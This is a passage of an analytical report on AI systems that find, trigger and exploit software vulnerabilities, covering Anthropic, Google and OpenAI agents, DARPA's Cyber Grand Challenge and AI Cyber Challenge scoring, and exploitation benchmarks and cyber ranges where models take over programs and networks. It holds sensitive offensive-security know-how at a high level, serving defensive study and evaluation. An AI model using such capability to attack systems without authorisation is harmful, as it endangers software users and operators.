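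Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches in May. Many reports were still within the 90-day period, the company had probably missed some patches released without public notice, and its reports were adding to the work of overloaded maintainers. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The first explanation no longer applies to the early reports, but the third probably matters more now that there are three times as many reports.

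Patching goes faster when the people who run the search also own the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, a scanner based on a weaker model, patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Most open-source projects rely on volunteers, who receive reports from outsiders. Sending fewer reports may also help. Cornelißen runs a small AI search that checks each finding and sends it with evidence, and says projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

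Human review has been a bottleneck at Anthropic too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that by October the company's models had produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The company responded with OSS-Scanner, the service behind the 45 reports to curl. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as an optional fast track that sends maintainers the model's reports without human review. It is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

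In a trial of an early version, professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. That is a good result, but it covers only the highest-rated findings. A maintainer who accepts all findings will also receive many less important ones, as curl did.

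### Results from Google, OpenAI and XBOW

Google's Big Sleep is an agent that looks for unknown vulnerabilities. Google's threat intelligence team had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, but could not work out what it was. According to Techzine, Big Sleep identified the flaw in time to prevent the attack, which Google described as a first for an AI agent. In the same summer 2025 update, Google credited the agent with finding multiple other real vulnerabilities. These are Google's own claims, and Techzine does not report how many flaws were fixed.

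Google's other agent, CodeMender, focuses on fixing flaws. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, including some very large ones. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) repeated that number in July 2026 and added that people oversaw the work. A fix that a project has accepted is a stronger result than a flaw that only an agent has confirmed. However, CodeMender also rewrites old code to prevent whole classes of flaws, so the 72 fixes may not correspond to 72 confirmed vulnerabilities. Since July, the agent has also built exploits and run them in an isolated environment to check whether flaws are real.

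OpenAI's agent, Codex Security, begins by describing what a program does, which parts it trusts and where it is most exposed. The team that owns the code can edit this description. According to it-daily, the agent then tests suspected flaws in isolation, marks a finding as validated if it can reproduce an exploit, and proposes a patch. The Hacker News (2026) reported that during 30 days of private testing, the agent scanned 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to code) and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. Cyber Security News (2026) counts 14 CVE entries from scans of open-source projects.

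OpenAI has since reported scanning more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 codebases, with human reviewers marking more than 70,000 findings as fixed. That is over a hundred times Anthropic's 629 patches, but the two figures measure different things. A Codex customer can mark trivial weaknesses as fixed as well as serious ones, and doesn't have to wait for a volunteer in another project to act.

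In its May update, Anthropic mentions that XBOW, a company with an automated security-testing platform, tested Mythos Preview. XBOW called the model a "significant step up over all existing models" on its benchmark for exploiting web applications. This opinion is independent, but benchmark results don't show how many flaws XBOW has confirmed in real software or how many of them have been fixed.

| Agent | Published result | Who confirmed it | Fixes |
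|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview and other Claude models | 6,009 real findings among 6,376 reviewed | Outside security firms | 629 patched by maintainers |
| Big Sleep | Multiple vulnerabilities and one prevented attack | Google | No figure |
| CodeMender | Security fixes in open-source projects | Google's reviewers and the projects that accepted the fixes | 72 |
| Codex Security | 11,353 critical and high-severity findings in one month of testing | The agent, for findings it could reproduce | More than 70,000 marked as fixed by users since March 2026 |
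| XBOW's test of Mythos Preview | Highest performance on XBOW's web benchmark | XBOW | Not applicable |

Anthropic's figures are the most informative in the table because they include the number of findings the outside firms rejected and the number of reports still waiting for a patch. A reader can therefore calculate rates as well as totals.

### Flaws that set off no alarm

Most of the evidence for accurate confirmation comes from memory errors. Carlini and colleagues chose them partly because sanitizers make them easy to verify. They also wanted difficult targets, and much of the most important software is written in languages that allow memory errors. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's earlier search with Opus 4.6, which produced more than 500 findings, also focused on memory errors because they are easy to confirm. A perfect record on these errors is therefore weak evidence of accuracy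 on other kinds of flaws.

If the badge program printed a staff badge for anyone who typed "staff" after their name, an agent could see the badge and notice nothing wrong. To recognise the flaw, the agent has to know that guests must not get staff badges, a rule the organisers may never have written down. Another conference might intend its staff to register this way.

Developers therefore ask people to supply the missing rules. Codex Security has an editable description that can record whom a program should trust, and maintainers who use OSS-Scanner can specify which inputs to treat as hostile. With a clear rule, an agent can test whether a guest can get something reserved for staff. But a flawed rule makes the result unreliable, and the model may misunderstand even a good one. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic warns that OSS-Scanner's reports can be wrong about a project's security assumptions.

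Agents do find flaws of this kind. OpenAI's list of important discoveries by Codex Security includes a way to bypass two-factor authentication and a way to get access without logging in, both in Gogs, a program for hosting code. Anthropic's published records also include authentication bypasses, though memory errors are more common.

In November 2026, Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, described using two free models to find a flaw in a WordPress add-on with more than 40,000 active installations (*I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, 2026). He found, tested and reported it in six hours. The flaw could let an attacker make a logged-in administrator's browser carry out unwanted changes. An outside organisation that handles such reports validated it within 24 hours, but people could not give the same attention to tens of thousands of candidates.

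### Whether a defender needs a full exploit

For a memory error, a trigger is usually enough to show that the flaw is real and to start repairing it. A search that reported only working exploits would miss flaws worth fixing. Carlini and colleagues thought the old FFmpeg flaw would be difficult to exploit. Mythos Preview also found a memory error in software that separates customers' virtual machines on a shared computer. It could not produce a working exploit, but the flaw would still let one customer crash the whole computer. Triggering the OpenBSD flaw is already an attack, because the crash itself is the harm.

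Including an exploit in a report can save the maintainer time. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Anthropic that a report with a real exploit is "basically job done for an engineer as you can verify it right away". A reliable trigger helps in much the same way, because the engineer can run it and see the failure. Anthropic's bug bounty for flaws in its own products similarly requires a working proof of concept and allows the company to dismiss theoretical reports written by AI.

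The better argument for exploits is that they help rank flaws, which Claude and the maintainers often disagreed about. But an exploit that works only in a specially prepared test copy would not show whether real users are exposed, which is the maintainer's main question.

Triggering a flaw in logic or permissions often means exploiting it. For example, the only way to show that a guest can get a staff badge is to get one as a guest. A developer could limit an agent to triggers and lose little when it searches for memory errors, but an agent that has to confirm permission flaws will often need to carry out the forbidden action. This makes it hard to reliably confirm every kind of flaw for defenders without using exploits.

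### Confirmed findings as training data

The records of these searches could become valuable training material. A record of a confirmed flaw can show how the agent found it, and the 367 findings that outside firms rejected are examples of convincing mistakes. Maintainers' severity ratings and accepted patches could help a model learn to rank and repair flaws, skills that most of the training projects described earlier did not measure. But the material would be weighted towards memory errors, and thousands of records would describe flaws that nobody has patched yet.

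Xiaomi and Bugcrowd already build training tasks from confirmed flaws in real software, but neither example shows a developer training a model on its own deployed agent's successful searches for flaws.

Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit vulnerabilities. They attribute its skill, including its ability to write working exploits, to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Their statement does not rule out security tasks in a broad training mix or cover later models.

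Within CodeMender, Google developed Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model tuned to identify, test and patch serious flaws. Poireault reports that Google offers it only to governments and trusted partners because of its dual-use capabilities, but does not say whether the training data included CodeMender's own confirmed findings.

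## Competitions that pay for proof

AI developers rarely publish exactly what they reward in training, so it is hard to trace a model's skills back to the reward. Contests are easier to study because entrants need to know the scoring rules and the results are public. DARPA has run two contests in which fully automatic systems earned points by proving that software had flaws. The two contests used very different scoring, and teams built very different systems for them.

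### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven machines competed for more than eight hours. The organisers had written programs for the contest and hidden flaws in them. Each machine ran its own copy of every program, and could replace its copies with repaired versions or attack its rivals' copies.

In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain the scoring they helped to design. In the qualifying round, an input that crashed a program was enough to prove a flaw. The 2016 final rewarded something close to a working exploit. A machine had to either control certain details of the crash, which stood in for running an attacker's code, or extract a few bytes of secret data, which stood in for theft.

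In each of 96 rounds, a machine's score for each program was

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the program worked badly or slowly. The organisers included it because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the machine's copy of the program and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of rivals that the machine successfully attacked.

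Price and colleagues calculated what different strategies would earn on one program. For the final, they assumed a single rival that does nothing.

| Strategy | Qualifying round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and repair | 4 | 4 |
| Repair only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

A machine that only attacked got nothing in the qualifying round, but in the final it could do as well as one that also repaired its programs. A machine that only repaired its programs did no better in the final than one that did nothing.

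In the final, repairing a program could raise a machine's score only if rivals attacked that program. The machine scored zero for the program in the round when it installed the replacement, and rivals could download the new version to look for remaining flaws. If rivals attack an unrepaired program in every round, it earns 1 point a round. With a perfect repair, it earns 0 in the first round and 2 in each later one, so its total is higher from the third round on. If nobody attacks the program, the repair loses 2 points.

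The scoring also had effects the organisers hadn't intended. One team designed its attacks to slow down its rivals' programs as well as break into them, because slow programs lost availability points. Most teams avoided the network filters the rules allowed, and some said afterwards they could not predict how much a filter would slow their own programs.

DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem, a machine from the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, ahead of Xandra and Mechanical Phish. Mayhem won despite doing nothing for about the last 30 rounds. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) recalculated the scores from DARPA's data and found that a machine that did nothing for the whole competition would have scored 258,500 points, compared with 270,042 for Mayhem, 262,036 for Xandra and 254,452 for Mechanical Phish. The idle machine would have come third and won $750,000.

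The idle machine's exact placing is uncertain. Some attacks may have failed against every rival only because the rivals had already repaired the flaw, and those attacks would have worked on an idle machine. It would have lost 100 points for each one, so only 41 of them would have dropped it to fourth, in a contest with about 1,400 chances to attack a program in a given round. But it would still have been competitive, so much of the teams' work on attack and repair earned few points or even lost them.

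*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a similar simulation by a competitor as a warning that a single security score can encourage bad strategies. By contrast, fuzyll blames the difficulty of the task and the immaturity of the machines. On that view, the design was sound, because only a machine with both a proof and a repair could score well consistently.

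### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

For the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, DARPA moved from specially written programs to real open-source software in C and Java, and the systems no longer attacked each other. To prove a vulnerability, a system had to supply an input that reliably crashed the program, without having to take control of anything. In the badge program, the long name that caused a crash would have scored, with nothing extra for a name that printed a staff badge. But the organisers also planted some flaws that let an input run commands or reach forbidden files, and triggering one of those is already close to exploiting it.

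Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024, and the seven that reached the final received $2 million each to improve their systems. According to *SoK*, a 2026 analysis of the contest by its organisers and members of three teams, the final lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in altered copies of projects such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Flaws they had not planted also counted.

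A system had to look either for any flaw in a whole program or for one that a recent change had introduced or exposed. It could submit proofs and patches in both cases. It also received bug reports, some of them false, and had to judge whether each described a real flaw. It could also submit *bundles* to show which proofs, patches and reports concerned the same flaw.

The rules banned human help. When the scored round opened in June 2025, the organisers cut the teams off from their own systems, so nobody could restart a crashed component or correct a mistake. The systems could use approved commercial models but had very little other internet access.

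A patch had to keep the program working and stop every known proof of the flaw, including those from the organisers and rival teams. *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, argues that this rule pushed teams to repair the cause of a flaw instead of blocking one input. The rule also gave teams a reason to attack each other's patches, since a new proof could show that a rival's patch was incomplete. Trail of Bits, which came second, designed its system to look for such opportunities.

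DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) bans ways of earning points without solving the task. For example, teams could not submit patches that hid a flaw from the sanitizer or use a model that merely stored a list of known flaws. People reviewed the results afterwards, which was feasible because teams made only about 590 submissions, excluding duplicates.

### A worked example

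A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, which is why DARPA (2025) described patching as having three times the weight of finding. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline. The guide multiplies them by

time multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)

A correct bundle containing a proof and a patch added half their combined value, plus up to 3 points if it also matched a bug report. An incorrect bundle lost points instead. The organisers then multiplied the total for each assignment by

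accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of counted submissions that were correct. Duplicate proofs did not count against a team, but duplicate patches did.

Suppose a system has 24 hours for an assignment and submits a proof after six hours and a patch after 12.

- Proof: 2 × (0.5 + 18/48) = 1.75 points
- Patch: 6 × (0.5 + 12/48) = 4.5 points
- Bundle: (1.75 + 4.5) / 2 = 3.125 points
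- Total: 9.375 points, with no deduction because all three submissions are correct

The next table shows how the score changes if the system submits something else.

| Submissions | Points before deduction | Accuracy multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof only | 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Correct patch only | 4.5 | 1 | 4.50 |
| Proof, correct patch and bundle | 9.375 | 1 | 9.38 |
| The same, plus two useless patches | 9.375 | 0.974 | 9.14 |
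| Proof, wrong patch and bundle | 0.875 | 0.802 | 0.70 |

The three-to-one weighting understates the value of a proof. A system that already has a patch gains 4.88 points by adding the proof and the bundle, while a system that already has the proof gains 7.63 by adding a patch. A proof also lets the system test its patch before submitting it, so although the contest awarded the most points for patches, the most reliable way to earn them was to make the program crash first.

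Two useless patches took off only 0.24 points here, so a system with several correct submissions could risk a little guessing. The penalty rose quickly, though, and a third useless patch would have taken off another 0.35. Guessing was much riskier inside a bundle, where one wrong patch left the system with less than half the points it would have earned for the proof alone.

### The results of the final

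The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, they had found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws and so gave the final figures as 77% and 61%, which still appear in some news reports. The average patch took 45 minutes, down from two hours in the semifinal.

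These are combined results, and no single system did as well. The improvement cannot be attributed to better systems alone, because the final had different programs, larger budgets and looser rules on what counted as a proof. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself.

Many of the planted flaws were not especially hard to find. In tests for *SoK*, ordinary fuzzers run under good laboratory conditions found 34 of the 63. They found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated formats. A simple patching agent repaired 31 flaws. The paper concludes that a system that applied such basic methods reliably could have finished in the top three.

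However, the finalists together found 22 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, 15 of them in assignments that pointed to a recent change. This seems to be mostly due to language models, which could read the change, work out what kind of input would reach it and write a program to produce that input.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java, and the systems patched 11. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, reports that all 11 patches were for Java and that three came without a proof. *SoK* gives a later count of 25 real flaws, of which the systems patched 12.

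DARPA's figure of about $152 per successful task appears to include duplicate submissions. Carney's slides define a success as a proof, patch, report assessment or bundle, and give total spending as $359,000. That implies about 2,360 successes, but the teams made only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates. One team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Without duplicates, the average cost per success was more than $800.

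### Three winning designs

The table compares the three prize-winning teams, using the figures in *SoK*. The counts exclude duplicate proofs but include real flaws.

| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | $4 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Correct proofs | 43 of 43 | 28 of 31 | 34 of 55 |
| Correct patches | 31 of 37 | 19 of 24 | 20 of 63 |
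| Points lost to inaccuracy | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.2% |
| Spending on computing and models | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |

Team Atlanta, led by researchers at Georgia Tech, reports that separate groups designed its three independent flaw-finding systems and shared as little as possible, so that a failure in one would not stop the others. The team combined eight patching agents in a similar way and used the proof to check their work. It could also generate patches without a proof, but after much debate it switched this feature off to protect its accuracy.

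Trail of Bits divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools were weak. For example, a model might write a program that generates promising inputs, and a fuzzer would then vary and test them. The team avoided expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-range models were good enough for small, well-defined tasks.

The security company Theori gave its agents much more freedom. Conventional tools flagged thousands of possible flaws, and the agents decided which were plausible, tried to trigger them and wrote patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews with the teams, reports that Theori was willing to submit up to two patches without a proof for every patch that had one.

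Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of a deduction for inaccuracy. It had about 227 points before the deduction, compared with 220 for Trail of Bits, and finished nearly nine points behind. Second place would have paid it $1.5 million more. Patches without proofs may not have been the main cause of the deduction, because most of Theori's errors came in bursts on a few assignments. Team Atlanta also credits Theori with three correct patches for which Theori had no proof.

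The scores are a weaker measure of the designs than they seem, because Trail of Bits and Theori both largely stopped scoring partway through the final. The most likely cause was Wireshark, whose test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space. Team Atlanta kept scoring, although its system failed on every assignment involving one Java project. Just before the entry deadline, the team had also found a mistake that might have stopped its system from patching anything. The rules banned human help, which made such failures very damaging, so the contest rewarded reliable engineering at least as much as skill at finding flaws.

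The weight on patches also affected the rankings. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had 41 correct proofs, almost as many as Team Atlanta, and the second-highest discovery score. But a bug in its submission software left it with only three correct patches, and it finished sixth.

### Few teams trained a model

As far as Trail of Bits knows, only Team Atlanta used specially trained models. *SoK* partly confirms this, reporting that two teams trained open-weight models but only one used them in the final. Team Atlanta's model was a version of Llama that helped its patching agents find relevant code.

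The rules allowed custom models, but teams had to publish them and give the organisers everything needed to reproduce them, including the training data. Training was also expensive and might not have worked, whereas teams could use leading commercial models immediately, with donated credits. The contest's rewards therefore changed the software that engineers built around existing models but had little effect on the models themselves, so the contest is only indirect evidence of what happens when a model trains on confirmed exploits.

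### Skills that earned few points

A system could earn at most one point for judging a bug report, and most of the winning designs weren't suited to the task. Five of the 13 reports in the final were false. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits accepted a report only if they had a proof that matched it, so they could confirm a real flaw but never reject a false report, which is the limit Dijkstra described. Team Atlanta also matched proofs to two of the false reports by mistake. 42-b3yond-6ug had a language model judge the reports and got 10 of the 13 right.

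The scoring gave no credit for judging how serious a flaw was. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* describes how, after the contest, outside engineers reproduced 27 possible real-world flaws before contacting maintainers. All 27 were genuine faults, but some were not security problems by the projects' own standards. Apache POI, for example, tells users to expect errors when it processes documents, so an input that merely causes one is not a vulnerability. Curl's maintainers had the same problem with Anthropic's reports. Woeste suggests that bug-finding systems should check a project's documentation before reporting anything.

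### Releasing the systems

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems under open-source licences, which allow anyone to use them for any purpose. It released four of the systems on the day it announced the winners and planned to release the other three within weeks. It had also published the code that the machines produced in 2016.

The two releases carry different risks. The 2016 proofs came close to real attacks, but they worked only on artificial programs that nobody used. The newer systems search software that hospitals and power companies depend on, and they stop once they find a crash. An attacker would still have to turn that crash into an exploit, but this would be easier than starting without one.

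*SoK* acknowledges that people could adapt the systems to generate exploits, or use the proofs of real flaws before users have installed the patches. The organisers therefore withheld details of those flaws until a fix was out or 90 days had passed. The paper defends publication because the systems also repair what they find, which helps defenders act before attackers do. This argument is reasonable for a maintainer who uses the whole system, but an attacker can run only the part that finds flaws.

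For a while, cost and complexity limited who could use the systems. Team Atlanta's competition version needed a large cloud installation, so the team planned a simpler one that would run on a single workstation. The simpler version would be practical for both volunteer maintainers and attackers with little money.

The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts two projects that grew out of the contest. One is FuzzingBrain, the system that came fourth, and the other is OSS-CRS, a framework for running such systems on open-source software. Woeste gives these results for three teams' later work:

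| Team | Vulnerabilities found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22, including 12 in the Linux kernel and related components | No figure |

Maintainers have fixed 58% of FuzzingBrain's findings, a much larger share than of Anthropic's reports, but FuzzingBrain has found far fewer flaws.

General-purpose agents have also caught up with the specialised systems, scoring higher on PatchBench. Stronger models may make some of the elaborate designs used in the contest unnecessary, although *SoK* argues that conventional tools will remain useful because models still hallucinate and give inconsistent answers.

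The contest may still influence how models are trained. DARPA planned to publish its challenges and records of the systems' work, and 42-b3yond-6ug is building a platform for training and testing security models and agents.

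## Does the reward always build attack skill?

When training a model to trigger software flaws works, it almost certainly teaches the model part of what attackers do. The evidence that the same reward teaches the model to take control of machines is much weaker. Evidence from the strongest models of 2026 suggests that never rewarding a model for breaking software mostly does not keep it from learning to attack.

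### What triggering a flaw teaches

To crash the badge program, an agent has to notice that nothing limits the length of a name, find how typed input reaches the code that stores it, and produce a name long enough to do damage. A thief who wants a staff badge has to do the same, and then make the extra letters change the right word. The defender's task is therefore the first stage of the attacker's, so we can conclude without an experiment that an agent trained to be better at causing the crash also becomes better at that stage of the theft.

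Benchmarks for exploitation reflect the overlap between triggering a flaw and exploiting it. ExploitBench, from Brumley's team, divides exploitation into a ladder of 16 capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says the ladder starts with reaching the faulty code and reproducing the crash. A model that can only trigger flaws therefore earns part of the score for exploiting them. For some flaws, such as the one in OpenBSD, an attacker needs only to trigger the flaw.

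Xiaomi's small experiment with trigger tasks shows that rewards can work, but they can also fail to teach much, as in OpenAI's training of gpt-oss.

The added skill matters less if attackers can already get models that have it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, reports that every model tested on ExploitBench could reach or trigger the flaws it includes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes a claim by the security company Aisle that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. If so, one more model that can cause crashes gives attackers little they don't already have.

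That argument is weaker for flaws nobody has found yet, because a benchmark that describes the flaw leaves out much of the search. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 discovered new vulnerabilities in 5% of CyberGym's target programs with one try and in over 33% with 30 tries. Thirty tries at one task cost about $45. A modest improvement in skill could therefore produce many more real findings for any attacker or defender who can afford to keep trying.

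### From a crash to control

An agent that can crash a program may still be far from controlling it. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Carlini and colleagues published supporting figures the next month. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, and Mozilla had patched them. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

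The 181 figure counts successful attempts rather than separate vulnerabilities, so Mythos Preview may have exploited some flaws many times. Even so, it often exploited flaws that its predecessor had found but could hardly exploit.

Anthropic also grades crashes by how much control they give an attacker. It runs each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and places the worst crash the model can cause on a five-step scale. Step 1 is a basic crash. Step 5 means that the attacker fully controls what the program does next, and the steps between represent increasing severity. Carlini and colleagues give these results:

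| Severity of the crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 150 to 175 | 595 at steps 1 and 2 together |
| Step 2 | About 100 | (included above) |
| Steps 3 and 4 | 1, at step 3 | A handful |
| Step 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as its predecessors, but it also achieved ten complete takeovers, all in fully patched programs, while its predecessors achieved none. Fewer than 2% of its crashes were complete takeovers. Many flaws cannot give an attacker that much control, so the rest are not all failures of skill.

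Results from browsers show the same gap. ExploitBench tests models on 41 past vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It checks each capability automatically and repeats the more advanced checks under varied conditions so that a model can't pass with a memorised answer. According to Cheng and colleagues, only models since Opus 4.6 got further than triggering the flaws, and most of those failed to get past the engine's internal barrier, which limits the damage a flaw can do. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 of the 41 targets. No other model did so using the benchmark's standard software, though one did on two targets with privately developed software. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's designers verified the results.

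On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 157 flags through the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 captured 15. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI they estimated that an attacker could take control in 60–70% of the 898 tasks under the standard conditions. If the figure is 65%, about 584 tasks are solvable, and Mythos Preview solved about 27% of those and Opus 4.6 under 3%.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was also much better at starting exploits than at finishing them. UK AISI and CAISI found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench overall but ran its own code on none of the 41 targets, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. On the hardest tests in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, the model showed relevant skill in vulnerability research but never achieved a confirmed security impact.

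This gap can close quickly. In September 2026, five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen the benchmark's material in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent V8 vulnerabilities (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and during the tests it found two zero-days and used them in an exploit.

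### Two skills that can improve separately

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed discovery and exploitation separately. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

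Epoch AI measured discovery by counting published vulnerabilities because it had no suitable benchmark that was hard enough. High- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models to help defenders search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of them with the same funding. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation, but that it remains unclear how much the model improved discovery on a fixed budget.

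The analysis gives defenders one reason to want the more dangerous skill of building exploits. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because its strong ability to build exploits lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real.

So a model can be good at triggering flaws and poor at taking control, and a reward that stops at the crash need not produce a model that goes further. That doesn't make the reward harmless, even if it teaches the model nothing about exploitation. In a simplified attack on an unfamiliar program,

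chance of taking control = chance of triggering a usable flaw × chance of exploiting it

Suppose a model triggers a usable flaw in 30% of programs and can exploit 2% of those flaws, so it takes control of 0.6% of the programs. If training raises the share of programs in which it triggers a flaw to 60% but doesn't improve its ability to exploit flaws, it takes control of 1.2%. For a model that can exploit 40% of the flaws, the same training raises the share of programs it controls from 12% to 24%. Successful attacks double in both cases, but the second model gains 12 per hundred programs and the first gains fewer than one. A reward for crashes is therefore riskier in a model that is already good at exploiting the flaws it triggers.

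It is less clear whether practice at triggering flaws also raises the second figure. The scores of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 aren't enough to tell, because so much else in the model's training changed too. In the AI Cyber Challenge, engineers built the systems to stop once they had a crash, so their stopping there isn't evidence of what the models inside them could have done.

When the reward depends on taking control of a system, as in the Linux study by Normann and colleagues, designers should expect the trained model to be able to do so, at least against familiar weaknesses.

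### From one program to a whole network

Taking over a program is usually only one part of an attack on an organisation. Researchers test the rest in cyber ranges, and the results don't closely match those on browsers. The Last Ones, a range built by AISI, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the joint evaluation, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

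The same model had failed to take control of a single browser engine, so attacking a weakly defended network evidently doesn't require the hardest kind of exploit. Irregular says its own longer challenges tested whether Kimi K3 could keep track of an attack through application logic, login credentials and several systems, and recover from repeated setbacks. Much of that work takes persistence and organisation. Developers who are reassured by a model's failure to turn crashes into control may therefore be wrong about what limits its attacks.

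The Last Ones is fairly easy, though. It has no active defenders, no penalty for triggering alarms, and an attack route that its designers planted. AISI has since built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route, so models have to find their own way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

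Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. If the model's true success rate under the test conditions were 78%, it would succeed in all 12 independent runs only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably higher. But those conditions were favourable, because AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start.

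Outside testers have found limits as well. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. Its evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system in expert-led tests. The two companies may have used different targets or defined "hardened" differently.

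The Zero Energy result is strong evidence that the best models can now find flaws and use them to take over a network. It doesn't show whether rewards built that skill, because OpenAI describes Astra's tests and safeguards in some detail but doesn't disclose which training tasks produced it.

### Skill that nobody set out to train

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's attack skill to general improvements rather than explicit training. This account is the main evidence that a model can learn to attack without being rewarded for it. Carlini and colleagues add that the same improvements made the model much better at patching vulnerabilities.

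This is plausible because debugging and exploitation draw on much of the same knowledge. A programmer who hears that the badge machine sometimes prints nonsense after long names has to work out which part of memory the extra letters overwrite. A thief needs the same information to produce a staff badge. Both jobs also require a model to read a lot of code, form a theory about how it behaves, test the theory and carry on after it fails. Developers reward these habits in ordinary programming tasks, and they couldn't avoid doing so without making their models worse at programming.

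Six months before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a policy of training for defence. It had assigned a small team to improve Sonnet 4.5's ability to find vulnerabilities in code, patch them, and test for weaknesses in simulated security systems. The team "deliberately avoided enhancements that clearly favor offensive work", such as advanced exploitation and writing malware. Anthropic described the security skills of its earlier models as by-products of building generally useful assistants.

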